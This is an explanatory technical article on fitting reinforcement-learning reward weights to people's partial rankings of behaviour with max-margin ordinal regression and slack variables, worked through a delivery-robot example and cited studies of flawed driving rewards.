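# Learning reward weights from partial rankings of behaviour with max-margin ordinal regression

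## What are reward weights, and why learn them from rankings?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and the system's designers must decide how to compute it. Often they measure several things that matter in the task, such as progress, time and damage, multiply each measurement by a fixed number, and add the results. These fixed numbers, called reward weights, determine how much of one good thing the program should give up to get more of another, and people find them hard to choose.

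An alternative is to show a person examples of behaviour, ask which ones are better, and compute weights that reproduce the answers. Max-margin ordinal regression searches for the weights that satisfy the person's judgements by the largest margin. It also works with a partial ranking, in which the person has compared only some of the pairs.

### From rewards to points in space

The agent is the part of the system that chooses actions, such as the software that decides where a delivery robot drives. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in every state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it.

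Most systems discount that sum by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Most tasks involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Training therefore aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories it might produce.

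A linear reward has the form r(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is the list of measurements, or features, in state s, and w is the list of weights. The dot is an instruction to multiply each feature by its weight and add the products. Under a reward of this form the return takes a very simple shape:

G = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) = Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)

G = w · Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) = w·μ

The first line is the discounted return with the linear reward substituted in. In the second, w moves outside the sum because it is the same at every step. The remaining sum, μ, lists the trajectory's total for each feature, with later amounts discounted. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) applies the same step to a whole policy by averaging these totals over its runs. A "behaviour" can therefore be one recorded trajectory or a policy summarised by its averages, and in both cases its score is w·μ.

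A linear reward scores a behaviour using only its feature totals, however long or complicated the behaviour is. Each behaviour can therefore be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature, and two behaviours at the same point get the same score whatever the weights are.

Take a delivery robot with two features, parcels delivered and near-collisions. Its owner has recorded four short runs. Without discounting, each run's feature totals are plain counts.

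| Behaviour | Parcels delivered | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

The owner's order is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, where ≻ means "is better than". If w₁ is the weight on parcels and w₂ the weight on near-collisions, A scores 2w₁, B scores 3w₁ + w₂, C scores w₁, and D scores 3w₁ + 3w₂.

### How hand-set weights go wrong

With only two features, the owner might be able to pick the two weights by hand, but real tasks have more features, in units that do not convert into one another. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, yet they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for "driving well". Drivers constantly trade off speed, following distance and lane changes without assigning numbers to those trade-offs.

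The weights are also hard to interpret once someone has chosen them. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced an open driving simulator in *CARLA* and trained a car on a weighted sum of five terms. The car gained 1,000 points per kilometre of progress towards the goal and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It lost 2 points for moving fully onto the sidewalk, 2 for moving fully into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 per unit of collision damage. We can't tell from the collision weight alone whether a crash is heavily penalised, because that depends on how large the damage readings get and how much reward the car gains in the meantime. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, make the same complaint about collision penalties in general.

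One published driving reward shows how far off the result can be. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to get through a busy roundabout. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, later reconstructed the reward, partly by writing to the researchers. Every tenth of a second, the car earned up to 5 points for speed, reaching the maximum at 5 metres per second, and lost 0.1 points for the passage of time. It lost 10 points for a collision, 1 for leaving the lane, and a small amount for steering.

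Knox and colleagues then calculated the undiscounted return of two imaginary drives on a 125-metre route. In the first, the car drives perfectly for half the distance and then crashes. It earns 625 points for speed and loses 12.5 for time, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane, which leaves 601.5. In the second, the car stays parked until the 50-second limit runs out and finishes with −50. The crash therefore scores higher than staying parked. The collision penalty cancels what the car earns in about a fifth of a second of driving. It would have to exceed 661.5 points, some 66 times its actual size, to reverse the order with everything else unchanged.

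Chen and colleagues found that their car handled the roundabout well despite the flaw, since a completed drive earns 1,225 points and an agent that can finish the route has a strong incentive to do so. But the weights also make even the crashing drive outscore the parked one, so no risk of such a crash, however high, would make staying parked the better choice. A designer who had watched only the successful car would have had no reason to notice this.

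Knox and colleagues were able to run the test on nine published driving rewards, and seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply. Eight of the teams behind the rewards they studied most closely described their design process. All eight had written a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This is slow because each adjustment requires retraining the agent. Knox and colleagues also suspect that it fits the weights to one learning algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects when either changes.

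Tuning reward weights is difficult even for people who know exactly what they are aiming at. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which a small craft has to touch down between two flags. The practitioners watched 15 pairs of clips and knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred. After every change of weights they saw the return of both clips, so they could check whether the preferred one scored higher. Five of them worked with that information alone. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. The other six also saw a single score, from −1 to 1, for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. They made 44 changes on average,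 and their agents landed in 63 per cent of attempts. With groups this small, the difference in landing rates is very uncertain, but both groups made dozens of changes by hand to get a weighted sum to agree with a list of comparisons, a task better suited to a computer.

An obvious shortcut is to describe the goal in words and have a large language model write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* on simulated problems, including controlling vehicles on a highway. They gave the model a detailed description written by another model with access to the code of the true reward. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the resulting rewards' agreement with the true reward was 1.00 for one traffic objective but only 0.17 for the other. A good description can therefore help in some cases, but someone still has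 to check the resulting weights.

### What people can say instead

The crash test worked because people can tell that a parked car is better than a wrecked one without a theory of driving. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it difficult to give behaviours consistent numerical scores, but that judging one better than another is "sometimes easy". An owner who gives a delivery run 7 out of 10 has to remember what a 7 meant yesterday, but can say which of two runs was better just by comparing them.

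Muslimani and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can easily tell apart two very different trajectories may struggle with two similar ones, and a hurried owner will get some of those wrong. Each comparison also provides little information, so a method that learns from comparisons needs several of them and has to tolerate errors.

An agent can also learn from an expert's demonstrations, either by copying them or by inferring a reward that would explain them. This requires someone who can do the task well, which rules out many tasks that people can judge but not perform. Demonstrations also leave gaps. Chen and colleagues note that expert drivers seldom demonstrate dangerous situations, so a car that learns only from these drivers has few examples of how to handle them.

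Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove that a flawless demonstration can fail to reveal part of the reward. In their example, an agent has three options: a best one, a mediocre one and a terrible one. The expert always takes the best. A reward of 1 for that option and 0 for the other two explains everything the expert did, but it treats the mediocre option and the terrible one as equal. Ranking behaviours of varying quality restores that difference. Similarly, an expert operator of the delivery robot would demonstrate only run A, which would not show that C is better than D.

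### Order without distances

A ranking is ordinal data, meaning that its values have an order but no meaningful distances between them. In a race, for example, the finishing places are the same whether the winner beat the runner-up by a second or an hour. Likewise, the owner's ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D doesn't show whether A is slightly or vastly better than B.

Ordinal regression is the family of methods that predict ordered values without assuming distances between them. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear formula to numbers, would require turning the places into marks, say 4, 3, 2 and 1. These marks have equal gaps that the owner never stated, and least squares tries to match the gaps as well as the order. For the robot, it gives weights of about 1.72 for a parcel and −1.47 for a near-collision. Run B then scores 3.70 and run A 3.44, which puts the owner's second choice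 first. (Adding a constant to the formula happens to correct the order in this example.)

Giving up distances has a price, which is that the overall size of the weights becomes unknowable. Suppose behaviour i scores higher than behaviour j, so that w·μᵢ > w·μⱼ. Multiply every weight by the same positive number c. Both scores are now c times what they were, and i is still ahead:

(cw)·μᵢ = c(w·μᵢ) > c(w·μⱼ) = (cw)·μⱼ

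With weights of 1 and −0.5, the four runs score 2, 2.5, 1 and 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 10 gives scores of 20, 25, 10 and 15, which are in the same order. A negative multiplier would reverse every comparison, and zero would make all the scores equal. The order alone can therefore determine at most the direction of w, meaning the signs of the weights and the proportions between them. This matters little for choosing behaviour, since a policy with the highest expected return under w also has the highest under 10w.

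If we assume that the robot's owner values parcels, we can set the parcel weight to 1. The direction of w then depends only on the penalty for a near-collision, measured in parcels, and the other weight is minus this penalty. The weights of 1 and −0.5 make the penalty half a parcel, which is too small because B then scores above A, and D above C. A penalty of three parcels is too large, because A, B, C and D then score 2, 0, 1 and −6, which puts B below C. A penalty that reproduces the owner's order must therefore lie between half a parcel and three parcels.

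## How does a ranking become a max-margin problem?

When the delivery robot's owner prefers run A to run B, this rules out all weights under which B scores at least as high as A. A range of weights usually remains after all the comparisons, so a fitting method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) takes such a rule from the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. Among the weights that reproduce the ranking, the rule picks those that make the smallest score gap between a preferred run and a less preferred one as large as possible relative to the size of the weights. The paper covers objects in general and its tests use documents, but the method applies unchanged to behaviours.

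### From a comparison to a constraint

Suppose a person judges behaviour i better than behaviour j. The weights w agree with this if i scores higher:

w·μᵢ > w·μⱼ

w·(μᵢ − μⱼ) > 0

w·d > 0

Here d is the difference vector, the feature totals of the preferred behaviour minus those of the other. It is all that the fit takes from a comparison, so two long recordings reduce to something like "one parcel fewer and one near-collision fewer". The owner's order A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D gives three comparisons between neighbours:

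| Comparison | Difference vector d | Condition w·d > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | (−1, −1) | −w₁ − w₂ > 0 |
| B ≻ C | (2, 1) | 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 |
| C ≻ D | (−2, −3) | −2w₁ − 3w₂ > 0 |

The other three pairs add no new conditions. For example, the difference between A and C is the sum of the first two vectors in the table, so its condition holds whenever theirs do.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ > 0, so the ranking implies that parcels are good and we no longer have to assume it. With the parcel weight at 1 again and p for the near-collision penalty, the three conditions become p > 1, p < 2 and p > 2/3. Any penalty between one and two parcels therefore reproduces the owner's order. The lower limit comes from the owner preferring run A to run B, which delivers one more parcel but has one more near-collision.

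Linear formulas often include an intercept, a constant b added to every score. It has no effect here because it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

(w·μᵢ + b) − (w·μⱼ + b) = w·(μᵢ − μⱼ)

A constant reward at every time step cancels only if the runs have the same length, because a longer run collects it more times. It acts as the weight on one more feature, the number of steps.

### Requiring a margin

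Penalties of 1.01 and 1.99 parcels barely reproduce the ranking. At 1.01, run A beats run B by a hundredth of a parcel. It seems safer to choose weights that maximise the smallest gap between a preferred behaviour and the one ranked below it. But scaling up all the weights widens every gap without changing the ranking, so we have to measure the gap relative to the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

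One way is to hold the length at 1 and maximise the smallest gap. Another is to hold the smallest gap at 1 and minimise the length. Both lead to the same proportions between the weights. To see why, take weights of length 1 whose smallest gap is m, and divide them by m. The smallest gap is now 1 and the length is 1/m, so the largest m goes with the shortest vector. The usual form is the second:

minimise ½‖w‖²

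subject to w·d ≥ 1 for every comparison

The 1 only sets the scale of the weights. Requiring a gap of 10 would make them ten times as large, in the same proportions. The required gap must be positive, because if the constraint were w·d ≥ 0, the shortest solution would be w = 0, which gives every behaviour the same score. Squaring the length and halving it doesn't change which vector is shortest, and makes the derivative w.

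Herbrich and colleagues leave out the ½ and add slack variables, which let some comparisons fall short of the margin when judgements conflict. Without slack, this is the hard-margin problem, which has a solution only if a single set of weights can satisfy every comparison.

The problem can also be viewed geometrically, with each difference vector d as a point. The equation w·d = 0 describes a line through the origin, or a plane when there are more features, and all the points must lie on the same side of it. A point's distance from the line is w·d/‖w‖. The nearest points have w·d = 1, so the geometric margin is 1/‖w‖, which grows as ‖w‖ shrinks. The same margin appears among the behaviours themselves when, as in Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, the ranked items are projected onto the direction of w. It is the distance between the two closest projections.

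The solution can depend on the units of the features, because the length of w combines all the weights. Suppose the only comparison has d = (1, −1). The shortest solution is w = (½, −½), which makes one unit of the first feature worth as much as avoiding one unit of the second. Recording the second feature in tenths of a unit changes d to (1, −10) and the shortest solution to (1/101, −10/101). An original unit of the second feature then counts 100 times as much as a unit of the first, although the behaviours and the judgement are the same. It therefore makes sense to put the features on comparable scales before fitting.

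### Solving the robot example

With the margin of 1, the owner's three comparisons become:

−w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

−2w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1

Adding the first two constraints gives w₁ ≥ 2. The first constraint also requires w₂ ≤ −1 − w₁, so w₂ ≤ −3. The shortest vector within these bounds is (2, −3). It also satisfies the third constraint, since −4 + 9 = 5, so the solution is w = (2, −3). One near-collision therefore cancels the reward from 1.5 parcels.

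Under these weights A scores 4, B scores 3, C scores 2 and D scores −3. The length of w is √13, so the geometric margin is about 0.28. Changing the units would not alter the trade-off here, because this solution makes both weights as small as possible.

The penalty of 1.5 parcels lies halfway between the limits of 1 and 2. With the parcel weight at 1, A leads B by p − 1 and B leads C by 2 − p. Raising the penalty widens the first gap and narrows the second, and they are equal at 1.5. The max-margin rule makes the gaps equal, although the owner never said that A beats B by as much as B beats C.

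Two comparisons, A ≻ B and B ≻ C, determine the weights. Run C leads D by 5, far more than the required 1, so deleting C ≻ D leaves the weights at (2, −3). Deleting A ≻ B changes them to (1, −1), which makes A and B tie. Deleting B ≻ C changes them to (−½, −½), so the robot loses reward for every parcel it delivers. In both remaining comparisons, the better run has fewer parcels as well as fewer near-collisions, so neither shows that the owner wants parcels delivered.

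### The weights as a sum of differences

The same pattern holds in general, and Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, show why. Give each comparison k a multiplier αₖ ≥ 0 and form

L = ½‖w‖² − Σ αₖ(w·dₖ − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Σ αₖdₖ

So the fitted weights are a weighted sum of the difference vectors. A multiplier can be above zero only if its comparison meets the margin exactly, with w·dₖ = 1. For the robot, the multipliers are 8 for A ≻ B, 5 for B ≻ C and 0 for C ≻ D:

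8(−1, −1) + 5(2, 1) = (2, −3)

Substituting the sum for w turns the original problem into its dual, which has one unknown per comparison where the original had one per feature:

maximise Σ αₖ − ½ Σₖ Σₗ αₖαₗ(dₖ·dₗ)

subject to αₖ ≥ 0

At the robot's solution the dual objective is 13 − 6.5 = 6.5, the same as ½‖w‖² in the original problem. This confirms that (2, −3) is optimal.

Anyone who programs the dual from the paper by Herbrich and colleagues will find an extra condition that the multipliers sum to zero once each is given the sign of its pair's label (+1 if the first member is better, −1 if the second is). This condition applies to support vector machines with an intercept. If we always subtract the worse behaviour from the better one, every label is +1, and the condition would force all the multipliers, and therefore all the weights, to zero.

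If the compared behaviours never differ in some feature, every difference vector has a zero for that feature, and so does w, because it is a weighted sum of those vectors. If all the robot's runs had used the same amount of battery, for example, the fitted battery weight would be zero however much the owner cared about battery life.

The dual uses the data only through dot products. Replacing these with a kernel, a function that computes dot products between transformed features, gives a nonlinear scoring function. This is a problem in reinforcement learning because a nonlinear function of a run's totals generally does not split into a separate reward for each time step.

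### Why it is also called a ranking support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. To use one on a ranking, we represent each pair of behaviours by its difference vector and label it according to whether the first or the second behaviour is better. Swapping the two behaviours reverses the signs of both the vector and the label, so their order within the pair doesn't matter. Joachims, who wanted to learn the order of search results from users' clicks, named this method the Ranking SVM in 2002. He observed that it is equivalent to a classification SVM on difference vectors and similar to the method of Herbrich and colleagues.

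The theorem behind this equivalence is older and does not depend on margins. Herbrich and colleagues consider objects that each have a rank, and a learned rule that predicts the ranks. An inversion is a pair of objects with different ranks that the rule fails to put in the right order. They prove that the rule's average number of inversions equals its error rate as a classifier of pairs, up to a constant that is the same for every rule. So finding the rule with the fewest inversions is the same as finding the classifier with the fewest errors. The robot's least-squares weights, for instance, make one error in six pairs.

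A classifier that judges each pair separately can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Herbrich and colleagues point out that this can happen even with the best possible classifier of pairs. Using weights on features avoids the problem, because each behaviour gets a single score and ordering behaviours by score can't produce a cycle.

To explain why a wide margin should help with new pairs, Herbrich and colleagues give a result separate from the theorem, an upper bound on the probability that the rule orders a new pair wrongly. The bound applies only if the rule orders every training pair correctly. It falls as the number of training pairs grows, and widening the smallest gap can also lower it. Scoring functions that must keep objects far apart can arrange fewer objects in every possible order, so they are less likely to fit the training data by accident.

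This supports maximising the margin, but the bound is too loose to show how many comparisons are enough. At 95 per cent confidence, it stays above 100 per cent until there are about 390 pairs, even if its complexity term is 1, the most favourable non-zero value. A complete ranking of 29 behaviours produces that many pairs, but the robot has only six. The bound also assumes that the new objects come from the same source as the training objects.

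Herbrich and colleagues tested the method in two experiments. In the first, they scattered 1,000 points at random over a square, gave each a score from a nonlinear formula plus noise, and cut the scores into five ranks. They trained on between 5 and 45 points, with 100 random training sets of each size, and measured how many of the remaining pairs each method misordered. A multi-class support vector machine, which treats the five ranks as unrelated classes and fits ten boundaries, learned much more slowly than ordinal regression. Ordinal regression places all its boundaries along one score, so it can use the order of the ranks.

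In this experiment, ordinal regression learned at nearly the same rate as support vector regression, which fits the ranks as if they were ordinary numbers, although the paper's abstract lists regression among the methods that ordinal regression outperforms. Herbrich and colleagues attribute the similarity to the tolerance they chose for support vector regression, which suited the spacing of the ranks. They also gave all three methods a kernel that can represent the true formula exactly, so the test shows how quickly the methods learn under favourable conditions.

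The second experiment used 107 medical documents that people had judged relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to a question about hormone replacement therapy. After training on 6 to 24 documents, ordinal regression again ordered the rest better than the multi-class machine. The experiment covered only one of the 106 queries in the collection, and neither experiment involved training an agent.

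A complete ranking of 1,000 behaviours contains 499,500 pairs, and this number can become a practical problem. In *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs*, Chapelle and Keerthi (2009) note that any software for linear support vector machines can fit a ranking from a list of difference vectors, but a long list makes it very slow. In the same medical collection, which they also used, each training set produced an average of about 350,000 pairs. Their algorithms avoid building the difference vectors and ran about five orders of magnitude faster than the software Joachims had released.

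Chapelle and Keerthi also found that the ranking support vector machine had an undeserved reputation for poor results. Earlier benchmark tests had stopped its slow solver after 5,000 iterations. When they let the solver finish, the method gave the best published result on the medical collection. A person comparing robot runs by hand will rarely produce enough pairs for speed to matter, but checking that the solver has finished is still worthwhile.

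### Finding consistent weights with a linear program

The max-margin problem is a quadratic program, with linear constraints and a squared objective. A linear program, whose objective is also linear, is simpler and can find weights that fit a ranking, but it does not give the single max-margin answer.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, represent reward as a table with a value between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair. They keep every table under which each preferred trajectory scores no more than a tolerance ε below its rival. This gives a set of rewards rather than a single one, without requiring a model of how people make mistakes. But if ε is zero or more, the set includes a table of zeros, which is useless for training. To exclude it, they suggest requiring the preferred trajectory to score higher by a fixed amount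 wherever the feedback justifies a strict gap.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues for the version they use with reward weights:

find w

subject to w·d ≥ ε for every comparison, and ‖w‖₁ ≤ B

Although ε is also called a tolerance, here it is the lead that each preferred behaviour must have over the less preferred one. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and limiting it to B keeps the weights from growing indefinitely. A tie is written as the equation w·d = 0.

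This program has no objective to maximise or minimise, so a solver may return any weights that meet the constraints. With ε = 0.05 and B = 1, the robot's near-collision penalty can be anything from about 1.11 to 1.86 parcels. Penalties in this range agree on the four runs but can rank other runs differently. For example, a fifth run with six parcels and three near-collisions would be worth about 2.7 parcels at the lowest penalty and about 0.4 at the highest, so it could rank above or below run A, which is worth 2. At the max-margin penalty of 1.5, it would be worth 1.5 and rank below A.

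Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such disagreements to decide what to ask next. For each new pair, they compute the smallest and largest difference in score that the remaining weights allow. If one is negative and the other positive, the existing comparisons don't determine which of the two ranks higher, and an answer would rule out some of the weights.

To get a single answer, we can give the program something to maximise. Kim and colleagues suggest maximising the lead of expert trajectories over poor ones when further information is available. If A is the expert run and D the poor one, this gives a penalty of 1.86 parcels, the top of its range, and leaves B ahead of C by only the minimum of 0.05. Maximising ε instead gives weights of 0.4 and −0.6, and the penalty is again 1.5 parcels. This amounts to a max-margin method with a different measure of length. The two measures agree for the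 robot but can give different weights on other problems.

### Fitting the weights without planning

The quadratic and linear programs use feature totals, which are simple sums for recorded runs, and don't require a model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. Methods that infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations, known as inverse reinforcement learning, usually have to do much more than compute these sums.

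The method of Abbeel and Ng also uses a max-margin step, with constraints of the form w·(μ_E − μⱼ) ≥ t, where μ_E holds the expert's feature totals, μⱼ those of an alternative policy, and t is the margin. But the demonstrations supply only the expert's side of each comparison, so the algorithm has to generate the alternatives. It starts with a random policy and finds the weights that maximize the expert's margin over it. It then solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list of alternatives, and fits the weights again. The loop ends when no weights separate the expert from the whole list by more than a small threshold. In one test on a simulated grid, Abbeel and Ng plotted the progress over 30 rounds.

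Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, because of this repetition, traditional methods of this kind need a number of interactions with the environment that grows exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. They reduce this number by starting the learner from states that the expert visited, which gives the learner less to explore. Their learner still has to interact with the environment while it searches for a reward.

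A ranking already contains the worse behaviours, so no one has to train policies to generate them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, get the same benefit when they fit a neural-network reward to ranked demonstrations, with a logistic loss instead of a margin. They learn the reward from the rankings by two-class classification, which requires no access to the environment, and then train the agent once on the finished reward.

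The agent still has to learn from the fitted reward in the environment, and if the ranked behaviours are policies, someone first has to run each one there often enough to estimate its average feature totals. But the robot's owner can add a comparison, refit the weights and look at the new scores before deciding whether to train the robot.

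## What do slack variables do when judgements conflict?

Suppose that, a week after ranking the four runs, the delivery robot's owner compares runs A and C and picks C. The comparisons now form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, so no set of scores can satisfy them all. The hard-margin problem therefore has no solution, even though only one answer conflicts with the original ranking.

Mistaken judgements are common. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, put realistic error rates between 5 and 38 per cent, and cite earlier experiments in which a 10 per cent error rate made the trained agent significantly worse. Slack variables keep the problem solvable by letting any comparison fall short of the margin, with a penalty for the shortfall.

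### The soft-margin problem

Each comparison k gets its own slack variable ξₖ, and the total slack joins the quantity to minimise:

minimise ½‖w‖² + K Σ ξₖ

subject to w·dₖ ≥ 1 − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0 for every comparison

The penalty constant K is the price of one unit of slack. Most papers call it C, but here C is one of the robot's runs. Without the ½, as in the version by Herbrich and colleagues, the constant has to be twice as large to give the same weights. (The dual problem they print matches the version with the ½.)

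The size of the slack shows what has happened to a comparison:

| Slack ξ | Lead of the preferred behaviour, w·d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or more | Right order, full margin |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Right order, but too small a lead |
| 1 | 0 | Tie |
| Above 1 | Below 0 | Wrong order |

Every reversed comparison adds more than 1 to the total slack, so the total is at least the number of reversed comparisons. Minimising that number directly is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. A plain count also ignores how badly each comparison fails, as Wirth and colleagues (2017) point out in their *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Survey*.

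For any given weights, the smallest slack that meets the constraints is max(0, 1 − w·d). Substituting this removes the constraints:

minimise ½‖w‖² + K Σ max(0, 1 − w·dₖ)

The function max(0, 1 − u) is the hinge loss. It is zero when the lead u is 1 or more, and rises linearly as u drops below 1. The other term, ½‖w‖², is a regulariser, which keeps the weights small. *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2006) puts the constant on the regulariser instead and minimises Σ max(0, 1 − w·dₖ) + λ‖w‖². The two problems have the same solution when λ = 1/(2K).

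Wirth and colleagues list seven studies from 2010 to 2015 that used the hinge loss to learn from preferences in reinforcement learning. The hinge loss is still used for reward models, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists it as a common choice, along with the logistic loss.

The fitted weights are still a weighted sum of difference vectors, w = Σ αₖdₖ, but each multiplier now has an upper limit:

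0 ≤ αₖ ≤ K

A comparison with positive slack has a multiplier of exactly K, however badly it fails. K therefore limits how much any single comparison can influence the weights.

### How large should the penalty be?

Without the stray answer, the robot's largest multiplier was 8, so any K of 8 or more leaves the weights at (2, −3). A smaller K shortens the weight vector by letting comparisons fall short of the margin, even though these three comparisons do not conflict. At K = 2 the weights are (1, −1), and A and B tie. At K = 0.05 they are (−0.05, −0.15), so the robot loses reward for delivering parcels and B scores below C.

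When K is small enough that no comparison reaches the margin, every multiplier equals K and the weights are K times the sum of the difference vectors. Pairs of behaviours that differ greatly then dominate, as C ≻ D does here. When K is very large, the solution has the lowest total slack that any weights can achieve, and the length of w only breaks ties between weights with the same total. This is what we want if the answers are reliable, but it gives errors a lot of influence.

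Published values of K vary widely. Herbrich and colleagues used 1,000,000 in both of their experiments. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) applies the soft-margin problem to comparisons between an agent's trajectories and uses 100. These values don't carry over to other problems because the right K depends on the units of the features. If we record both of the robot's features in units a tenth of the size, the difference vectors become ten times as long, the weights need to be only a tenth as large, and their squared length falls by a factor of 100. A K of 0.08 then has the same effect as a K of 8 had before. The features in *APRIL* are the fractions of time that the agent spends in different situations, so the difference vectors are short and need a larger K.

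The usual way to choose K is to set aside, say, a fifth of the comparisons and fit the weights to the rest with several values, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. We then keep the value whose weights order the most held-out pairs correctly, and refit to all the data. Holding out every comparison that involves certain behaviours is better than holding out comparisons at random, because a randomly chosen comparison may already follow from those used in the fit. For example, weights that satisfy A ≻ B and B ≻ C must also satisfy A ≻ C, so testing them on that last pair is uninformative.

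The robot has too few comparisons for this, because C ≻ D is the only one of the original three that weights learned from the other two predict correctly. The owner's ranking contained no errors, so the poor result comes from the shortage of data and is no reason to lower K. In larger data sets the held-out answers contain errors too, so even perfect weights would predict some of them wrongly.

### What a cycle costs

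The difference vectors of a cycle add up to zero, because each behaviour's feature totals appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a cycle of m comparisons this gives, whatever the weights are:

Σ w·dₖ = w·Σ dₖ = 0

Σ ξₖ ≥ Σ (1 − w·dₖ) = m

A cycle of three comparisons requires at least 3 units of slack in total. Raising K cannot reduce this minimum, and the weights only determine how the slack is divided among the comparisons.

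The stray answer C ≻ A has the difference vector (−1, 0). Adding it to those of A ≻ B and B ≻ C gives (−1, −1) + (2, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0). As long as none of the three leads exceeds 1, the slack in the cycle is exactly 3. If all the comparisons have the same penalty, the three in the cycle then cancel out, and C ≻ D alone determines the weights. For any K of 1/13 or more, the solution is

w = (−2/13, −3/13)

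The runs A, B, C and D score −4/13, −9/13, −2/13 and −15/13, so C comes first. Worse, the weight on deliveries is negative, because the cycle has cancelled B ≻ C, the only evidence that the owner wants parcels delivered. A robot trained on these weights would score highest by standing still.

Suppose the owner remembers being in a hurry when comparing A and C, so we halve the penalty on that answer. Cao and colleagues show that the soft-margin problem allows a separate penalty for each comparison, which becomes the upper limit on its multiplier. The limit is now K/2 for C ≻ A and K for the others:

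| K | Weights | Slack on A ≻ B | Slack on B ≻ C | Slack on C ≻ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.19, −0.46) | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | (1.4, −1.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 16 or more | (2, −3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The slack in each row adds up to 3, the minimum for the cycle. As K rises, more of it moves to the comparison with the lower penalty, and the original weights return once K reaches 16. The threshold is 16 because the multiplier for A ≻ B must be 8 + K/2 at these weights and cannot exceed K. If the stray answer had 90 per cent of the normal penalty, K would have to be at least 80. Any reduction in the stray answer's penalty lets a large enough K restore the weights, but no value of K restores them if the penalties are equal.

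Cao and colleagues, who worked on ranking search results, set higher penalties for mistakes near the top of the list. They also raised the penalties for queries with few pairs so that queries with many pairs would not dominate. The same adjustment could keep a person who has answered 500 comparisons from outweighing someone who has answered 20.

The owner could also compare A and C again. If they now choose A, and both answers stay in the data with the full penalty, the weights are (1, −1) for any K of 3 or more. Deliveries earn reward again, but A and B tie. To get back to (2, −3), we have to discount or delete the stray answer.

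### Finding suspect answers

In the last row of the table, the stray answer's slack of 3 accounts for the whole conflict. This suggests looking for stray answers by fitting the weights and then checking the comparisons with the most slack. Castro and colleagues propose something similar for demonstrators sorted into ranks. One version starts with a few demonstrators and adds others only if they need no slack. The other starts with all of them, then removes the one with the most slack or swaps their rank. They used removal to prune taxi drivers from a navigation dataset.

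In the robot example, however, the slack indicated the stray answer only because we had already given that answer a lower penalty. With equal penalties, the slack is 8/13 on A ≻ B, 20/13 on B ≻ C and 11/13 on C ≻ A. The largest slack is on B ≻ C, which is a sound answer, and the fitted weights rank the stray pair as the owner did. If we delete B ≻ C, the weights become (−1, 0) for any K of 1 or more. No slack remains, so the data look consistent, but the robot now loses a point for every parcel and nothing for a near-collision. Reversing B ≻ C gives the same weights.

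Adding comparisons one at a time has a similar weakness, because the result depends on their order. If C ≻ A and A ≻ B come first, B ≻ C needs slack, and we would reject it.

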